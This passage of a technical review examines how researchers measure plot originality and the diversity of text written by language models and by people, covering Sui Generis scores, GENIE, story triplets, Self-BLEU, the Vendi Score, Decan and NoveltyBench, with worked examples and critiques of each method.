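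Even a small rate of false matches could distort the score. If GPT-4 wrongly identified an echo in 5% of continuations, 64% of the sets of 20 would contain at least one false echo, and a unique segment would usually score far below 13.82. False echoes must have been rare in the human story that Xu and colleagues present as a high scorer, because a score of 12.85 requires finding no echo at almost every point. But even with an overall accuracy of 92%, GPT-4 could make more false matches for machine prose than for human prose, and this would exaggerate the difference between them.

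### Human stories against GPT-4 and LLaMA-3

Xu and colleagues collected 50 stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote their own versions from the same prompts or, for the television plots, from the first two sentences of each summary. The researchers scored each model's stories against continuations by that same model, and the human stories against continuations by each model.

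Human stories scored significantly higher in all four comparisons. At the low end, a GPT-4 story in which hell turns out to be a survival video game scored 0.20. If the echo rate were the same at every point, a typical plot element in that story would have turned up in about 82% of the continuations. Yet the two groups overlap. A human story about two men who spread lies to start a revolution scored 4.65, while a GPT-4 story told by a sympathetic villain scored 11.44.

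The prompt also affects the score. Scores for human and GPT-4 stories written from the same prompt correlated at 0.48, and scores for human and LLaMA-3 stories at 0.34. Some premises apparently lead to predictable plots whoever writes the story, so a comparison between writers is fair only if they work from the same premises.

Echoes became more common as the model read more of the story. One GPT-4 story begins in 1989 with a 2016 Toyota crashed into a lamp post. The discovery of a driver inside the car often recurred even when the model had read only two segments. The detective's visit to a scientist's laboratory recurred only in continuations that began much later, after the text had revealed that the driver was a physicist. The laboratory visit is a less obvious idea than the driver, but the plot leads towards it by that stage.

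The way the models sampled words for the continuations may have exaggerated the gap between people and models. The models chose each word of a continuation from only the most likely candidates, which together made up half of the total probability. The stories themselves had no such restriction. Continuations written this way probably contain fewer unusual plot elements, which would raise the scores of unusual human stories and make the models look more repetitive than they are in ordinary use.

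Xu and colleagues also measured how often the score fell by more than half from one segment to the next, and by how much. This "drop ratio" was between 7.8% and 11.3% for machine stories and between 0.4% and 3.7% for human ones. They attribute the difference to pacing, since the models often introduced a mystery and then hurried past it. But a story in which nearly every segment scores close to the maximum has few drops, whatever its pace, so the generally higher human scores could explain part of the difference.

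### Rare plots and readers' surprise

Four people read nine LLaMA-3 stories segment by segment and rated how surprising each of the 159 segments was, from 1 to 3. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the Sui Generis scores, while each reader's ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.49 with the average of the other three. The score predicted the group's average rating better than a single reader did, but the comparison slightly favored the score because an average of four people's ratings is less noisy than an average of three.

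This is a much closer match than Tutone and colleagues found between the Creativity Index and readers' ratings of creativity. The task was also narrower, because readers judged the surprise of one event at a time, which is closer to what the score measures. They agreed with the score mainly on the most and least predictable segments, and generally found segments with middling scores mildly surprising. All nine stories came from LLaMA-3, so the result doesn't show that readers find human plots more surprising than machine ones.

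To test whether the score depends on wording, Xu and colleagues had LLaMA-3 paraphrase ten human stories. The average Sui Generis score fell by 4% and perplexity by 15%. The rank correlation between the original and paraphrased stories was 0.75 for the Sui Generis score and 0.55 for perplexity. With only ten stories, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, but the smaller fall in the average Sui Generis score is what we would expect if it measures plot.

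### Comparing answers to questions about a story

A segment's Sui Generis score doesn't distinguish an unusual event from an unusual character or place. *GENIE* gives each story six scores, for its characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. The plot score is the average dissimilarity between answers to questions about the story's plot and those about the comparison stories' plots.

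Suppose the piano story is compared with four others on two questions, and the difference between two answers is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. The first question is what the woman discovers. The answer is "hidden letters" for the piano story and three of the others, and "a mouse's nest" for the fourth, so the average difference is 0.25. The second question is how the story ends. The piano story's answer is unrelated to the other four, so the average difference is 1. The piano story's plot novelty is the average of these two results, 0.625. The answers describe characters instead of naming them, so two stories about a baby whale match even if the whales have different names.

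The researchers tried this on 50 prompts. Twenty-one models supplied the comparison stories, and 18 mostly newer models wrote the stories to be scored. In one example, Llama 3.1 wrote about an alien botanist who disguises its spaceship as a tree and protects the Amazon. The story scored 0.85 for characters and 0.73 for plot but only 0.34 for setting. The low setting score makes sense because the prompt asked for a story about an alien and a rainforest.

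The earlier experiment with edited stories also shows why plot needs its own measure. Rewriting a story's plot raised *GENIE*'s plot score by 0.71 standard deviations, but raised the distance between whole-story embeddings by only 0.22. The Creativity Index rose by 0.93 standard deviations after a change of plot and by 1.29 after a paraphrase, so readers can't tell from a rise in the index whether the plot changed or only the wording.

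Plot is also one of the harder features to measure. The two annotators who compared each pair of answers had an agreement of 0.44 on plot and 0.76 on perspective, where answers such as "first person" are less open to interpretation. The model's agreement with the annotators was 0.55 on plot and 0.83 on perspective. Only 22% of the plot edits left the rest of the story largely unchanged, because new events usually require characters to behave differently. The experiment therefore shows that *GENIE* detects a new plot, but it is weaker evidence that the plot score responds to plot alone.

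The size of a *GENIE* score depends on details of the procedure. Short answers gave significantly higher plot scores than answers of unlimited length, although the rankings of stories were moderately similar. A plot score of 0.73 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores computed in the same way.

### Which of two stories is closer?

D K and Hatzel compare whole narratives. They object that the Sui Generis score is based on repeated elements in short segments, so it can miss a difference in the larger story. For example, a story in which a shipwreck teaches a woman to enjoy life contains much the same elements as one in which a happy life ends in a shipwreck, but in a different order.

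The method uses three stories written from the same prompt. An annotator reads a reference story and two candidates, then chooses the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference in themes, events and outcome, ignoring style. People find this easier than scoring a story for creativity. If a model's stories are all alike, annotators should nearly always choose the candidate written by the same model as the reference.

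The human stories came from WritingPrompts, with two for each of 44 prompts. Every story had between 200 and 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The researchers used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, to reduce the chance that one author had influenced the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, also wrote two stories per prompt.

Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. When a model wrote the reference, and a person and a different model wrote the candidates, they chose the model's candidate 91.1% of the time. When the same model wrote both the reference and the model candidate, they chose that candidate every time, though there were only seven such triplets.

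These judgements are too few to compare individual models, so the researchers automated the task. In the largest comparison, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, another model turned the summary into an embedding, and the candidate with the higher cosine similarity was counted as closer. This procedure agreed with the human judgements 82% of the time. GPT-5 agreed 81% of the time when it judged similarity directly, and a small model trained on GPT-5's decisions agreed 77% of the time.

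Self-similarity is how often a story is closer to a second story by the same model than to a story by a person or another model. Across 53,240 triplets, it was between 80% and 90% for most models. For people, the figure was only 30.8%, so a human story was usually closer to a machine story than to another person's story.

This would happen if the models' stories sat in the middle of the human ones. If human stories were points spread evenly around a circle, with the machine stories at its centre, each human story would be one radius from the machine stories but further than that from two-thirds of the other human stories. Another human story would then be the closer candidate only a third of the time. Real stories differ in many more than two ways, so the similarity to 30.8% is a coincidence. D K and Hatzel likewise conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, which resembles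 many individual human stories but lacks their variety.

A comparison within groups of models fits this account. With GPT-5 as the judge and only its most confident decisions counted, human self-similarity was 6.8% against four leading models, 21.6% against a group of mid-sized ones and 50.0% against versions of a small OLMo model, which means that people's stories were as close to OLMo's as to one another. Counting only confident decisions probably favours easy cases and exaggerates the contrasts, but the same trends appeared without this filter.

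The headline comparison is partly uneven because a model's self-similarity compares two stories by the same model, while human self-similarity compares stories by two different people. A person who wrote twice from one prompt might also repeat an idea. Comparing stories from different models avoids this problem, and those stories were also much alike. In the large automated comparison, a machine story was closer to a human story than to another model's story only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time.

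Asking models for something different helped only a little. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories by its group and told it to write one as different from them as possible. Models repeated themselves less, but their stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones. In *GENIE*, a similar instruction raised plot novelty by 0.02 on average. Raising the temperature reduced repetition noticeably in only one OLMo version, which had not yet been through preference training.

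### When models supply the comparison set

Human stories may get high Sui Generis scores only because they are compared with continuations written by models, which don't write like people. In that case, the scores wouldn't show that the stories are original. Suppose one novelist ends every book with a wedding and another ends every book with a shipwreck. Each shipwreck is unique compared with the first novelist's drafts, even though the second novelist is just as repetitive.

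Xu and colleagues describe the score as uniqueness among a model's own alternatives, and Jojic, in *Echoes in GenAI generations*, describes human writing as lying in the tails of the distribution of what models produce. A high score for human stories supports the claim that people write differently from models, but not that people's stories differ from one another. The low scores of machine stories are easier to interpret. If the plot elements of a GPT-4 story keep turning up in GPT-4's continuations, GPT-4 is repeating itself, regardless of how people write.

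The comparison is also uneven, because Xu and colleagues scored each machine story against continuations by the model that wrote it, but scored the human stories against continuations by a different writer. Part of the gap could therefore arise because a model's outputs resemble one another. D K and Hatzel found that stories by different models were also much alike, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. But models trained on much of the same text could share habits that people don't have, so similarity between models doesn't show that people avoid repeating themselves.

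The triplets with two human stories are a better test because they compare people's stories with each other. If people were as repetitive as models but had different habits, a human reference story should usually be closer to the other human story than to the machine story. The other human story was closer in only 30.8% of cases, which is strong evidence against the objection.

Human judges have barely tested this comparison. Only 11 of the 100 triplets they judged had a human reference, a human candidate and a machine candidate. Annotators chose the machine story in eight of the 11, and coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. These judgments are consistent with the automated result but too few to confirm it. The requirement of 100 upvotes may also have favoured unusual plots, in which case ordinary writers' plots could be less varied than those in this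 sample.

*GENIE* lets users choose the comparison set, so they could score human and machine stories against a large set of human ones. This would show whether people's plots are still unusual when compared with other people's plots. In the published experiments, models wrote both the comparison stories and the scored stories.

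## Measuring the variety of a set of texts, and testing it on people

D K and Hatzel compared stories three at a time. For a larger set, such as a chatbot's 100 poems about the sea, researchers usually compute a single number that measures the diversity of the whole set. Adding ten copies of the best poem makes the set less diverse, even though it now contains more good poems. Several formulas have become standard, but few researchers have checked them against differences that people notice.

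### Shared words

The simplest measure is distinct-n:

distinct-n = (different n-grams in the set) / (all n-grams in the set).

Suppose a chatbot writes three lines: "the sea is a librarian", "the sea is a clerk" and "the sea is a grave". They contain 15 words but only seven different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.47. Six of the twelve 2-grams are different, so distinct-2 is 0.5.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. Here the other texts in the set serve as the references:

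Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(text, other texts) over all texts in the set.

Four of the five words in "the sea is a librarian" recur in the other lines, as do three of its four 2-grams, two of its three 3-grams and one of its two 4-grams. BLEU multiplies these four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.67. The other two lines get the same result, so Self-BLEU is 0.67. A higher value means more repetition.

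The compression ratio, which Tutone and colleagues applied to the grammar of single stories, also works on the words of a whole set. A program joins all the texts into one file, compresses it, and divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher value again means more repetition. All three measures depend only on wording. If the chatbot had written "an archivist lives underwater" and "waves keep old records", the set would look varied on all three, although the idea had barely changed.

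### Average distance and the effective number of texts

Embeddings can detect when texts express the same idea in different words. The most common embedding measure, the mean pairwise distance, averages 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, as DSI does for pairs of words.

However, an average can hide duplicates. Suppose 100 poems consist of 50 identical pairs, and poems from different pairs have a similarity of 0. Only 50 of the 4,950 pairings are duplicates, so the mean distance is 0.99, even though half the poems are redundant.

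The Vendi Score handles duplicates better. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a forest as an effective number of species. Four equally common species give a score of 4, and the score falls towards 1 as one of them takes over. For texts, a program fills a table with the similarity of every pair, divides each entry by the number of texts, and computes the table's eigenvalues. These numbers describe how the set's variation divides into independent directions, and in this case they always add up to 1. With eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ,

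Vendi Score = exp( −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ) ),

where 0 × ln 0 counts as 0.

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2, meaning two completely different texts. If s is 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The sum in the formula is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, so the score is exp(0.325), or about 1.38.

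The 50 identical pairs score 50. If 40 of the chatbot's 100 sea poems were interchangeable and the other 60 had nothing in common with them or with each other, the score would be about 23. That is well below the 61 different ideas in the set, because 40 of the poems share one idea. The calculation needs no cut-off for treating two texts as the same, unlike claims of convergence based on the number of pairs above a similarity threshold.

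Friedman and Dieng compared programs that design molecules. One ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by the Vendi Score, because it kept producing clusters of nearly identical molecules, which average distance missed.

The result still depends on how the user defines similarity. Friedman and Dieng also scored sets of five captions for the same photograph, measuring similarity by shared n-grams. Captions by five people averaged 4.88 out of 5, while captions from a model using a standard search method scored about 3. Five people describing one photograph presumably mention much the same things, so the 4.88 probably reflects varied wording more than varied content.

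Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against using the mean pairwise distance at all. They benchmarked 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation with the correct order of the sets was 0.88 for a measure called Graph Entropy and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. The mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its correlation fell by about half on real sentences.

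Nobody rated the diversity of these sets, since the correct order came from how Su and colleagues built them. How poorly the mean distance performed also depended on the embedding model. A set of 10,000 sentences is very different from the five or ten stories a person can compare.

### Recovering a known difference

Researchers usually validate a measure of quality by comparing it with human ratings, but it wasn't clear that people could rate diversity reliably. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) therefore created sets of texts whose diversity they controlled, then checked which measures and which human raters could detect the difference.

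The three tasks were ending a five-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a three-word prompt. In the first test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. At a low temperature, most endings to one story about a fire were "It was a fire." At a high temperature, the endings varied more, but some made no sense, such as "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

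Distinct-n tracked temperature best, with rank correlations of 0.76 for story endings, 0.89 for replies and 0.91 for prompt completions. Ten crowd workers rated each set from 1 to 5, and the correlations for their average ratings were 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79. For a measure that averaged the distance between sentence embeddings, they were 0.65, 0.80 and 0.74. Because simple word counts tracked temperature better than people's ratings did, Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content.

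Another of their results weakens this argument. When workers were asked which of two sets was more diverse, they picked the one generated at the higher temperature 88% to 90% of the time, about as often as distinct-n scored that set higher. The workers' lower correlations in the first version may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of scoring a single set out of 5.

### Varying what people say or only how they say it

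The second test separated content from form more directly. Crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. They then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. One varied set of responses to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" A set that varied only in form included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

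Each task had 100 sets of each kind. These are the rank correlations between each score and the kind of set:

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings of the whole set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Even a perfect measure can reach a correlation of only about 0.87 when half the sets are of each kind and no two scores are tied. The raters' 0.85 for story endings is close to that limit, and a cut-off on their ratings classified 95% of those sets correctly. The best cut-off classified 90% correctly for sentence embeddings and 77% for distinct-n.

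Distinct-n did better than guessing because people can hardly say different things without using different words. To remove this advantage, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and sorted them by their distinct-n scores. They divided the list into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity from each group. In the resulting 3,000 sets, distinct-n was almost uncorrelated with content diversity.

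Holding form level also lowered the correlation for sentence embeddings, from 0.75 to 0.63 for story endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 for replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 for prompt completions. Part of their earlier success had therefore come from differences in wording. People did better than the embeddings on a sample of the levelled sets, with correlations of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84 against 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75.

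This is good evidence that people can recognize content diversity and that embeddings detect much of it. But the test used extreme cases, comparing a set of five different ideas with a set that repeated one idea five times. A set of 100 chatbot stories with similar plots falls between these extremes. The test also used no text longer than a single sentence, and sentences are much easier to compare than whole stories.

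*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) also reports that story endings in the paraphrased sets were more surprising to a language model than those in the other sets, even with no other ending in its context. Workers seem to have chosen unusually specific or dramatic endings to rephrase, such as "He scored winner". The two kinds of set therefore differ in more than diversity, which could distort any measure that responds to how unusual each text is.

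### How people rate diversity

Asking people to rate the variety of a whole set worked better than asking them how similar each pair was. In the temperature test for replies, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for the averaged pair ratings. Collecting the pair ratings also cost more, at $1,120 compared with $360. Tevet and Berant needed at least ten ratings for each of 200 sets to get stable results, and found that people struggled with sets of more than ten responses.

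Raters had difficulty separating form from content. Their ratings of content diversity alone were about as accurate as their general ratings. When they rated only form, their ratings still correlated with content diversity at 0.56 for replies. The wording of those sets did differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the whole correlation, since distinct-n reached a correlation of only 0.34.

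Poor writing can also lower a diversity rating. Tevet and Berant noticed this in pilot experiments, so they had workers rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

The same bias may have affected an experiment with whole stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* compares three methods of training a model to write more varied stories. Three people read each set of five stories and rated its quality and diversity from 1 to 5. One method, DDPO, scored 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, while another, DQO, scored 4.01 and 2.82. DDPO's lead in diversity was smaller than in the automatic scores, possibly because the raters were reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse. The study's own diversity score, which it also used as a training reward, matched the raters' ranking of the methods more closely than cosine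 distance did.

People may therefore underestimate the variety of bad writing, while formulas often overestimate it.

### Redundant scores and the effect of length

Many of the word-based scores measure nearly the same thing. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares them on news summaries by six language models. The compression ratio correlated moderately or strongly with most of the other n-gram scores, so it can replace them, and it is much faster to compute. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the compression ratio, so it added some information of its own. So did self-repetition, which counts how often a text's 4-grams appear in other texts.

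The comparison shows which scores are redundant, but it can't show which ones are right because no people rated the summaries. The sets also contained summaries of different articles, whereas a test of a chatbot's creativity would normally use many answers to one prompt.

Text length distorts most of these scores. The full news articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62. Their first three sentences averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37, so they looked more diverse even though the same journalists wrote them. Longer texts keep reusing common words and phrases, which lowers distinct-n and makes the file easier to compress. Self-BLEU was less sensitive to length.

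The length-adjusted formula that Tutone and colleagues used doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies it to longer n-grams by replacing the vocabulary size with the number of possible n-grams. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million possible 2-grams. A few thousand random draws would almost never repeat one, so the adjusted score is practically the same as ordinary distinct-2.

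Cutting all the texts to the same length is a cruder solution, but it works. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* did this, both the compression ratio and Self-BLEU showed less variety in the models' summaries than in human ones. Cutting stories, though, would remove the endings of the longer ones, so a set in which every mystery ends with the same confession could look more varied than it is.

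### Why noise looks diverse

Random strings share almost no phrases, so they get a very high distinct-n and a Self-BLEU near zero. They also compress poorly. A file of random lowercase letters can shrink only by a factor of about 1.7, which makes it look more diverse than any of the news texts. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can raise the Vendi Score too, and they advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

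In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) used short sentences about everyday situations to test the effect of bad writing. Models wrote sets of four sentences using a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". The researchers made some sets less diverse by adding paraphrases, and corrupted others by shuffling nouns, shuffling every word, or asking for grammatical nonsense.

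The diversity labels came from GPT-4o, which scored each set five times on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions not to reward nonsense. Five people checked its preferences on 70 pairs of fluent sets and agreed with it 80.6% of the time on average. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.45). This table shows how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse, for sentences by GPT-4-turbo:

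| Measure | All pairs | Fluent pairs | Corrupted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (up to 3-grams) | 48% | 74% | 28% |
| Distinct-4 | 64% | 62% | 66% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 77% | 72% | 81% |
| Vendi Score with embeddings | 79% | 78% | 81% |

Self-BLEU scored close to chance overall because it did fairly well on fluent sentences but much worse than chance on corrupted ones. The embedding measures did better overall, which supports Tevet and Berant's finding. The Vendi Score did only slightly better than the mean distance, perhaps because a set of four sentences can contain few hidden duplicates.

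Both sets in each pair in the last column were corrupted, so that column doesn't show that embeddings are unaffected by noise. The average scores are a better guide to the effect of noise. Shuffling every word raised the Self-BLEU version of diversity from 80 to 97 out of 100, but raised the mean embedding distance only from 0.27 to 0.28. Nonsense sentences had a mean distance of 0.42, so a model that wrote fluent nonsense would seem more diverse by this measure than one that made sense. People checked GPT-4o's labels only for fluent sets, not for the corrupted ones.

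Scores for single texts can also miss repetition between texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes two text generators whose perplexity fell below that of human writing as they used more computing steps, while their output as a whole became less like real text.

### Reading diversity from a model's predictions

The Decan measure is meant to reward variety without rewarding noise. It is based on the idea that a language model, given several answers to a prompt, should predict the next one easily if the answers are alike and with difficulty if they differ. Khoriaty and colleagues use a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not further trained as a chatbot.

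The program gives the base model all n answers in sequence and records its surprise at the last one, aₙ, in bits per byte. (A byte is roughly one letter of English text.) It repeats this for many random orders and averages the results. It also measures the model's surprise at each answer on its own. If these separate surprises average h bits per byte, coherence is

C = 2^(−h),

and the final score is

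Decan = C × aₙ.

Suppose each of five sea poems has a surprise of 1 bit per byte on its own, so C is 0.5. If the model's surprise at the fifth poem is 0.9 bits per byte with the other four in its context, the score is 0.45. If the surprise falls to 0.2 because the poems all describe record-keepers, the score is 0.10.

Artificial sets of ten answers show how well the coherence term works:

| Set | C | aₙ | Decan |
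|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 |
| One text, paraphrased | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of fluent text | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of text with scrambled words | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| Mixture of fluent and incoherent text | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Random characters get the lowest score, as they should, but scrambled text scores higher than fluent text, and the mixture scores higher than both. Part of the problem comes from the formula. If seeing some answers doesn't help the model predict the others at all, aₙ equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h), which rises until h reaches about 1.44 bits per byte. Most of the answers by Tevet and Berant's workers had a surprise between 0.65 and 2.20, so over much of the normal range, stranger writing raises the score.

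Khoriaty and colleagues collected no new human ratings. They tested Decan on Tevet and Berant's sets, whose labels came from the instructions to the writers. With the best cut-off, Decan classified 85% of the prompt completions in the full collection correctly, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings. For story endings with form held constant, Decan classified 63% correctly and sentence embeddings 80%. Even these results may slightly overstate Decan's accuracy, because the researchers chose the formula after seeing how it performed on the same sets. A larger base model did slightly worse on 11 of 12 comparisons.

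They fixed the formula before they applied it to four training stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. At each stage, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt. Longer answers give the base model more context, which lowers the surprise per byte, so they cut all answers to a prompt to the same length. They dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because some of their answers were too short.

The average score on 150 general requests was 0.481 for the base version of OLMo-2. It fell to 0.329 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 0.286 after preference training, and 0.281 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The scores also fell at every stage on 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that uses a classifier trained on human labels to group equivalent answers. A word-based score and an embedding score showed a similar loss of diversity.

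About three-quarters of the drop on the general requests came before preference training began. Some of that early drop may reflect better writing, since base models often ramble and Decan can give higher scores to moderately incoherent text. The later drops are harder to explain this way, because the model had already learned to answer fluently. But the requests covered ordinary chatbot tasks, so these figures don't measure how much variety the model's stories lost.

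### Comparing a set with a reference set

Another way to deal with noise is to compare the set with a reference set of texts that people already trust. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compute two scores from embeddings. Fidelity measures how close the new texts are to the reference texts, and diversity measures how well the new texts cover the reference set's range.

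For two sets of equal size, let N be the average distance from each new text to its nearest reference text. Let M be the average distance when the program pairs every new text with a different reference text and keeps the total distance as small as possible. With κ as the average distance within the reference set,

fidelity = exp(−N / κ) and diversity = exp(−(M − N) / κ).

If the reference set consists of two stories at positions 0 and 10 on a line, the average distance κ is 5, because the formula includes each story's distance of zero from itself. New stories at 1 and 9 are each one unit from a reference story, so fidelity is 0.82 and diversity is 1. If both new stories are at 1, fidelity is still 0.82, but one of them must pair with the reference story at 10, so M rises from 1 to 5 and diversity falls to 0.45.

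If the new stories are at −10 and 20, far outside the reference set, diversity is again 1, but fidelity is only 0.14. Noise can therefore still get a high diversity score, so detecting it requires the fidelity score as well.

Wang and colleagues increased the number of topics in sets of research papers and Wikipedia articles from one to ten. As intended, the diversity score rose in all ten collections they tried, while the fidelity score mostly showed no clear trend. They also created seven sets of maths problems by rewriting different numbers of original problems. Models trained on the more diverse sets solved more test problems, with a correlation of 0.97 between diversity and accuracy. No people rated the diversity of these sets, and none of the sets contained creative writing.

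A collection of stories unlike anything in the reference set would get a low fidelity score for the same reason that noise does. The method could show whether a chatbot covers the range of plots that human writers have already used, but it would penalize a chatbot that came up with a new plot.

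## NoveltyBench: counting answers that differ in a way users notice

Counting the different answers in a set doesn't penalize new plots, because the program compares a model's answers only with one another. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 language models. They counted how many answers in each set of ten would be worth showing to a user who had already seen the others.

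The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts, which ask for creative writing ("Tell me a riddle"), opinions, random choices, and facts with many right answers, such as a capital city in Africa. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected requests that allow varied answers, and its choices agreed with human labels 85% of the time in a check of 100 prompts. A model's average score therefore covers far more than creative writing.

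### Would a second answer add anything?

Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Answers that fail this test are functionally equivalent. Two stories with the same plot are equivalent, for example, even if the characters have different names.

To automate the test, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs. (The paper's appendix gives 71%, but 79% is probably right. Both places report an F1 score of 0.811, a measure that combines missed and false matches, and that score is possible with 21 errors in 100 pairs but not with 29.) With so few test pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 86%. The human labels are also hard to assess, since the paper credits one author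 with the annotation and gives no figure for agreement with anyone else.

The program then sorts a model's answers into groups. It compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group and puts it in the first group that matches. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. The number of groups is the distinct score. Four poems that compare the sea to a librarian, an archivist, a sleeping dog and a moneylender would score 3 if the classifier matched only the first two.

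Classification errors push scores towards the middle of the scale. If the classifier were wrong about each pair 20% of the time, independently of the other pairs, ten equivalent answers would form about 2.0 groups on average instead of one, and ten different answers would form about 5.5 instead of ten. The real errors can't be spread this evenly, because one model averaged 6.74 groups, which is more than 5.5. But a score near 2 could still come from a model that gave ten roughly equivalent answers.

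The number of groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because the classifier's matches are not always transitive. Suppose the sea is a librarian who files the dead in poem A, a librarian who charges fines in poem B, and a moneylender who charges interest in poem C. The classifier might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the poems arrive in the order A, C, B, they form two groups. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, the program compares C with either A or B at random, so they form two groups if it picks A and one if it picks B.

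Averaging over 1,100 prompts removes most of this randomness from a model's overall score, but the count for a single prompt remains unreliable. Repeating the grouping in many random orders would help and would take little computation, since ten answers make only 45 pairs.

### Giving repeats no credit

Zhang and colleagues combine variety and quality in a score called utility. They imagine a user who, after reading each answer, asks for another with a probability of 0.8. Later answers count for less because fewer users would get that far, and repeats count for nothing. For k answers with rewards u₁ to u_k,

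utility = (n₁u₁ + 0.8n₂u₂ + 0.8²n₃u₃ + … + 0.8^(k−1)n_k u_k) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^(k−1)),

where n is 1 for an answer that starts a new group and 0 for a repeat. With invented rewards, the four sea poems give:

| The sea as | Reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A librarian | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| An archivist (repeat) | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A sleeping dog | 6 | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| A moneylender | 9 | 0.512 | 4.61 |

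The contributions add up to 15.45 and the weights to 2.95, so utility is 5.23. It would have been 7.40 if the archivist poem had been a new idea. The archivist poem contributes nothing, even though its reward is higher than the librarian poem's, because the user saw the librarian poem first.

The rewards, from 1 to 10, come from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Utility therefore depends on a judge, unlike the distinct score.

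### Larger models, fewer different answers

These are the average scores for 14 of the 20 models:

| Family | Model | Distinct (out of 10) | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3 | 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
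| Gemma 2 | 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | full size | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude | 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude | 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |

The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini family all averaged fewer than three different answers in ten. Larger models usually gave fewer different answers than smaller ones in the same family, though GPT-4o and the largest Llama are exceptions. The Llama models come from three releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

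Poor answers probably account for part of the small models' lead. The smallest Llama had the most groups but a lower utility than the 3B and 8B versions, which suggests that many of its answers were different but poor. This explanation fits the smallest Gemma less well, because it had the highest utility of all 20 models. Low diversity limited Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility. It averaged 1.76 groups, so its utility could not have passed 3.6 even if every answer had earned full marks.

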